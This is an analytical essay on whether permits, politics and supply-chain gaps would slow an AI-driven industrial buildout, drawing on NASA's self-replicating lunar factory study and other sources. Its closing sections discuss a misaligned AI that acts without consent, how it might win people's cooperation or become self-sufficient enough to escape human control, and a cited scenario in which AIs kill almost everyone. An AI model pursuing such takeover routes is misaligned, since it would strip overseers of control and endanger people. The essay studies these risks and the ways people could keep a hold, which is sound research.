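Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. They were also worried about financing and returns, so the fall doesn't measure how much delay they expected.

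The new federal law will do little to stop these local restrictions, because most data centres are on private land and need state and local approval. It should help mainly with the power lines that serve them. Liu and colleagues report that the law also requires large data centres to pay for the infrastructure they need, which addresses complaints about household electricity bills but not those about noise and water.

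Generating power on site can avoid the grid but raises new objections. BloombergNEF estimates, as cited by Liu and colleagues, that completing every gas plant now planned for a data centre would raise American power-sector emissions about 10 percent above their 2025 level. Partly for this reason, 185 groups urged Congress in October to reject the permitting bill, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026).

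Developers could try to buy consent. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects them to offer more visible benefits, such as roads, schools and hospital improvements. They can afford to be generous, since 1 percent of the $35 billion price of a 1-gigawatt data centre's servers would come to $17,500 for each resident of a town of 20,000. A steelworks or solar farm could not pay nearly as much per resident.

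Payments to local communities may win less support if people object to AI itself. People who expect robots to take their jobs have little reason to welcome a robot factory, even if it pays for the local school. Unions, whose members build power plants and pipelines, endorsed the permitting law even as it divided some Democrats from environmental groups, according to Heatmap News' *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026). If robots were going to do that work instead, the law's supporters would probably lose one of their most useful allies.

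### What AI could speed up

Permits take time partly because specialists have to survey wildlife, model air pollution, write reports hundreds of pages long and answer thousands of comments. AGI could do most of the desk work in days, and agencies could use it to check applications as they arrive.

Suppose an approval takes four years: two and a half years for studies and drafting, six months for public comment and one year for a court case. If AI made the studies and drafting ten times faster, the approval would still take 21 months, 18 of them for comment and litigation. Some studies would also be hard to speed up that much. Drones can count nests over a wide area, for example, but only during the nesting season.

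Early evidence is more about how well AI tools read documents than how much time they save. *RAG vs. Long Context* (Phan, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on questions about American environmental impact statements. The models answered more accurately when software first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and they did better on factual questions than on open-ended ones. Current models are far more capable, so these weaknesses may be largely out of date. How much time the tools save on a real permit depends on what agencies allow them to do.

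Opponents can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector already uses it to help people write objections to planning applications. The new American law may encourage this, because anyone who might want to sue now has to raise every possible issue during the comment period. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but if it answered them carelessly, a court could still send the review back.

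Other delays are deliberate. A comment period gives people time to learn about a project and form an opinion, and Bookbinder points out that environmental groups use the review to organise. AI can summarise a report for residents, but it cannot make a town hold its meetings, argue and vote ten times faster, so a government can shorten these stages only by giving people less say.

Fast growth makes that choice harder. If output doubled every year, the economy would be 16 times larger at the end of a four-year process than when consultation began. Planners could ask for consent to a whole region's development at once, but residents would have to judge factories that nobody had designed yet.

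### Would production move elsewhere?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster. They thought most of these arguments were unlikely to be decisive, but considered the strength of the regulatory response one of the main open questions.

Binder doubts that regulation could stop the buildout, because production would move. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the whole United States refused them, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries refused, they would have to keep the technology out of every other country, and the temptation to allow it would always remain.

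The chemical plant that moved from Xiamen to Gulei fits this pattern, and data centre developers can also look for friendlier counties. But a place that welcomes the first few projects may not welcome a hundred more. Texas connects power plants to the grid unusually quickly and has attracted many data centres, yet Liu and colleagues report that it is among the states where a new governor campaigned on restrictions. If construction itself creates opposition, developers will keep losing permissive places, and will lose them sooner if growth is faster.

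Nuclear power is a better precedent for the view that regulation could work. Its share of world electricity has fallen from over 17 percent in the 1990s to about 9 percent, without any treaty against it. Many countries became afraid of the same accidents at about the same time, and tighter safety rules helped make reactors slow and expensive to build. However, countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, so they lost little. Binder argues that a country that gave up robots would fall behind by a factor of two every year.

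Governments might still agree to limit industrial growth, and keep to the limits, if they were afraid enough of losing control of AI systems, or if each feared the other's robot army more than it wanted its own. They could check compliance more easily than with an agreement about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers partly because each could count the other's by satellite, and thousands of square kilometres of new solar panels would be harder to hide than a missile silo.

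Control of chips would make such an agreement easier to enforce. Because mass production of advanced chips depends on ASML's machines, a few governments could deny a permissive country the computing it needed, even if it had ample land and ore. Their leverage would weaken as the country accumulated older chips, robots became able to run on smaller models, and China built more of its own chipmaking equipment.

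Binder's argument is therefore strongest against local and national bans, and weaker against an agreement that included the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries. Such an agreement looks unlikely at present. But for at least the first several years, it would need far fewer signatories than Binder suggests by saying that every country must be restrained.

### Special economic zones

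A government that wants growth but cannot change its laws everywhere might suspend them in one area. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China both create special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual red tape, because each government fears falling behind the other. In one of the scenario's two endings, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and the AIs then kill almost everyone rather than seek consent to use more land.

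Some special economic zones have grown very fast. China made Shenzhen one of its first in 1980, and over the next four decades the city's economy grew by an average of more than 20 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in less than four years. It grew by drawing in workers, materials and investment from outside. The US Department of Energy took a modest step toward such zones in July 2025, when it chose four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants.

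A zone would remove permit requirements for the factories inside it but not for distant mines, ports and power lines, so a country would need a very large zone or a chain of them along the supply routes. Exponential growth would also fill a zone suddenly. If industry doubles every year, a zone that is a quarter full will be full in two years, which is barely enough time for a legislature to debate the next one.

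### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so that they could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. Suppose a democracy starts its buildout two years before an equally large rival, but permits and public opposition stretch its doubling time to 18 months, while the rival's is 12. The rival will catch up six years after the democracy started, when both have grown 16-fold, and then pull ahead.

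The comparison assumes that the democracy keeps the same rules while it loses its lead. Democracies have set aside ordinary procedures in emergencies, as the United States did to expand arms production in the Second World War. The permitting law of 2026 passed with votes from both parties even without an emergency. Authoritarian governments also have reasons to hold back. They can override a village that objects to a mine, but they worry about mass unemployment, and a ruler might hesitate to let any company or province control millions of robots.

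## What an AI-run industry would still need from people

The growth estimates so far describe a national or world economy in which every supplier keeps selling. A smaller AI-run industry, or one that companies and governments refused to supply, would have to make more for itself. An industrial system's closure is the share of its parts and inputs that it can make itself. The world economy has complete closure because it has no outside suppliers. A country has less, and a single company has very little.

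### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tonnes, containing robots, chemical plants, workshops and solar panels, would spend a year setting itself up and then make another 100 tonnes of equipment every year. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years.

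*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts the calculation that made a self-copying factory on the Moon attractive. Starting with 100 tonnes of machines, making a million tonnes of solar cells there would take 6,000 years if the machines could not copy themselves, and less than 20 if they could. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the plan, and nobody has built such a factory.

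The study used a working assumption of roughly 100 tonnes for the lunar factory's size, because four Apollo missions could have carried that much, and one year for its copying time, which the team considered reasonable. The study is therefore not independent evidence that industry could double in a year, but its analysis of closure is useful.

A factory that copies itself needs closure in matter, energy and information. It also has to make parts in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, which has parts of its own. If each kind of part requires on average *r* new kinds to make it, a design that starts with *n* kinds ends up with

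n / (1 − r)

A list of 100 kinds grows to 1,000 if *r* is 0.9, and to 10,000 if it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know a complete list exists because the world economy makes everything it uses, but the items on that list might not fit into a small factory.

Earlier designs for space factories, which did not copy themselves, had reached 90 to 96 percent closure. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team found that the last few percent are the hardest to get from local materials. They calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of product to obtain every element in the product.

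| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Simplified lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90 percent of the material. A 100-tonne factory with the simplified design could get the rest from 4,500 tonnes of soil, while one built like American industry would need about 300,000 tonnes. Simpler machines made from common elements are therefore much easier to copy without help.

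### Why 95 percent can still mean a standstill

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95 percent of the mass of each copy of itself and imports the rest. Each copy needs 5 tonnes from outside, so a thousand copies need 5,000 tonnes. If the number of factories doubled every year, one factory would become about a thousand in ten years, and they would use about half of the 5,000 tonnes in the last year.

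A stockpile helps only briefly:

doublings before it runs out = log₂(1 + stockpile / imports per copy)

The factories could double about three and a half times with 50 tonnes in store, and between six and seven times with 500 tonnes. Raising closure from 95 to 99.5 percent would have the same effect as the larger stockpile.

After that, growth would depend on deliveries of imported parts. If outsiders sent 5 tonnes a year, the industry could add only one factory a year, however fast its own machines worked. If the parts wore out after ten years, ten factories would need all 5 tonnes for replacements, and growth would stop. Without deliveries, the factories would shut down one after another as parts failed.

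Mass is a poor measure of how much a missing input matters. A space factory design on the website of the National Space Society takes in about 150,000 tonnes of material, of which 4,900 come from Earth. The material from Earth includes 21 tonnes of trace elements called dopants. They make up 0.014 percent of all the factory's material, but without them it could not turn its 27,000 tonnes of silicon into working solar cells.

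*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft that could not make all of its own parts. It would mine asteroids and print about 47 kilograms of each copy, mostly structures and mechanical parts. The other 23 kilograms would come from Earth, including computers, sensors, solar cells and the electrical parts of motors. Current machines for printing electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the probe itself. But the Earth-made parts for ten copies would weigh 230 kilograms, and copying would stop when they ran out.

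*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes raising closure gradually. The lunar industry starts with about 8 tonnes of equipment and builds crude machines, at first 2.5 times as heavy as the originals because the local alloys are poor. Deliveries from Earth total 12 to 41 tonnes, depending on how fast the industry grows. Later generations make 90, 95, 99 and finally 100 percent of their electronics. If the industry never made its own chips, its imports would grow exponentially as it expanded. The modelling is rough and Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages as targets, so the paper explains why local chip making matters but is weaker evidence that robots could do it.

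### What is hardest to make on a small scale

NASA's team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". Some equipment in its design was close to the smallest practical size. The design had two 1.25-tonne acid plants for extracting metals, for example, and such a plant could not weigh much less than a tonne. Halving the factory's weight would have required a different process.

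Making advanced chips requires a far larger industry. One of ASML's EUV machines weighs roughly 180 tonnes, more than the whole lunar factory. An industry with 10,000 robots, each with 1 PFLOP/s of computing power, would use the machine for only about 13 hours to print all the robots' main processors. It would still need the whole machine, the rest of the fab, and suppliers for both.

An industry this small would do better to buy its chips in advance. At Binder's prices, computing for 10,000 robots would cost $140 million, and the servers would weigh only about 40 tonnes. Equipping 100 million robots this way would take more GPUs than the world makes in a year.

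| Input | Could industry stockpile it? | Could a cruder version replace it? | Could industry do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, if the industry is small | Older chips, in larger numbers | Not for running capable AI |
| Lithography optics | Only as spares | Older optics, for coarser chips | Yes, while stored chips last |
| Precision bearings | Yes, for years | Plain sleeves, which wear faster | In some machines |
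| Pure chemicals | Some, but others expire | Less pure ones, with more faulty chips | Not for making chips |

**Chips.** *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that robots on the Moon could not make transistors but could make vacuum tubes, the glass switches used in early computers. Tubes might control a motor, but they could not run a large AI model. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors, and the same number of tubes would draw 80 gigawatts at 1 watt per tube. Even simple tubes are hard to produce automatically. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper from a project to 3D-print self-copying machines, reports a nearly finished electric motor but no working tube.

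Mirrors for EUV machines, which print chips, are the hardest of these inputs to replace because so few companies can polish them. An industry needs new mirrors only to build more of these machines, so losing the supply would limit its growth long before it affected the robots already at work.

**Bearings.** A 100-tonne factory would struggle to make precision bearings, but many companies in several countries already make them. A large country would therefore hardly have a problem getting bearings, although an isolated industry would.

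**Chemicals.** Purified quartz keeps indefinitely, and gases keep for years in sealed cylinders. The light-sensitive films that fabs spread on wafers usually last a year or less, so a fab needs a supplier who is still in business and willing to sell.

Energy supply is easier to simplify. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that machines could build a Magnox nuclear reactor from lunar materials. Magnox reactors, an early British design, run on unenriched uranium, so they don't need an enrichment plant.

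### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AGI would supply most of the information that NASA's designers expected to send from Earth. It might still lack tacit knowledge, the habits and tricks that workers have never written down. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

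Recording workers' tacit knowledge would take time even if they helped. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an estimate that if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described the job aloud, AI developers would need months of recordings just to begin. The first attempt would probably fail, and such setbacks could stretch the process over several years. But people have to pass on a skill only once, whereas a growing industry needs more of a scarce part each time it doubles in size. The need for tacit knowledge would therefore limit growth strongly at first, but less as AI learns these skills.

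### Three cases of cooperation

How much these gaps matter depends on who is behind the buildout.

| Who directs the industry | Limits that loosen | Limits that tighten |
|---|---|---|
| A state that backs the buildout | Permits, land, finance, manufacturers' fear of overbuilding | Inputs from rival states |
| A company bound by law | Choice of country, access to foreign suppliers | Permits, finance, prices charged by sole suppliers |
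| A misaligned AI without consent | Permits, pollution rules, household consumption | Nearly every physical input, repairs, minimum scale |

A state could guarantee purchases of transformers, put its own projects first in the queue, order car plants to make robots and build up stockpiles in advance. But other states would have more reason to refuse to supply it than to refuse a private buyer, since a rival whose industry doubled every year would soon outgrow them. An alliance could produce more of what it needed within its own borders, though each member could then withhold its part. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan together have most of what advanced chips require, but they are short of rare earth refining. China has the refining capacity but lacks EUV machines.

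**A company.** A business can buy from countries that would not supply a rival government, and can build wherever permits come fastest. It has to pay its suppliers, however, and cannot compel them. Suppose parts from outside make up 40 percent of the cost of new capacity, and the suppliers triple their prices. By the cost-share rule, the doubling time becomes

1 + 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 times as long

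If suppliers refuse to sell at any price, growth stops once stocks run out. The company could respond by making the parts itself. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra expects AI companies to take over parts of their supply chain that automate too slowly. Cotra doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough, partly because earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work. That seems too short for parts of the chain such as chipmaking, since a new leading-edge fab takes three to six years to reach full production, and a company that also had to replace ASML would need longer.

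A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it acted without people's consent, it would not apply for permits or set aside output for households, so in principle it could reinvest everything. Reinvesting everything nearly doubles the growth rate in Binder's model, but the model describes an entire economy, with all its mines, fabs and power stations. An AI that people refused to supply would have only the machines it already controlled. If those machines could not make all their own parts, their long-run growth rate would be zero.

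### How strong a hold people would have

One view is that supply chains give people a strong hold over AI for years. A blog post from the research group AI Impacts argues that if everyone alive today suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too. According to The Sociable, a RAND report lists four things an AI would need to threaten human extinction, including the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers".

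Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Lee expects that number to stay high even when robots can do 99 percent of most jobs, because the remaining work is scattered. For example, one person has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and another has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

If 20 million workers were needed and one robot replaced four of them, as Binder assumes, 5 million robots could do the work. That is nearly a hundred times as many humanoids as manufacturers have built, but Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make about that many each year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. A shortage of robot bodies might therefore protect people for only a few years after robots become capable of the work. But the robots would also have to be spread across thousands of sites, and the production estimate assumes that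 people run the robot factories and sell them every part.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making more copies of itself if all humans died, is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

The opposing view is that an AI would gain people's cooperation long before it tried to do without them. It might not need force or secrecy, because companies already want to automate their factories, and each robot they install leaves the AI dependent on fewer workers. Cotra also considers it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while people still did essential physical work. An AI with that much cooperation would face the same limits as a state or a company, including the wait for mines, fabs and transformers, so its industry would grow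 no faster than theirs.

The second view of how the dependence would end seems more realistic. Withholding supplies works only if people recognise a danger and agree to act on it, and an AI that made its suppliers rich would give them little reason to do so. The first view is right about an AI that loses people's trust early, which could do great harm but could not build up an industry.

Refusal would also harm people more as they came to rely on AI. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, measures dependence by how much output would fall if people stopped working in an industry. In farming, output would still fall by 100 percent, because people have to drive the tractors out to the fields. Yet removing the machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90 percent. People and AI could likewise be unable to manage without each other, and a town that cut off an AI-run power company might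 lose its own electricity.

The newsletter uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can only just keep an industry going by themselves. People might not notice when AI production reached this point, because no company would hand over its plants to machines that could barely run them.

People could try to keep power over an AI-run industry by keeping one essential input under human control. Advanced chips are the best candidate, as they are for enforcing an agreement between states, but chipmakers have strong reasons to automate. Engineers could also build in a way to stop the machines. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes two kill switches for self-copying machines, and error correction to keep their instructions from changing as they multiply.

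Cotra would like researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it still needs. A fall from a million people to a thousand would matter a lot, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers might then be enough to keep the AI running. So far the only figure for how many people are needed is Cotra's guess.
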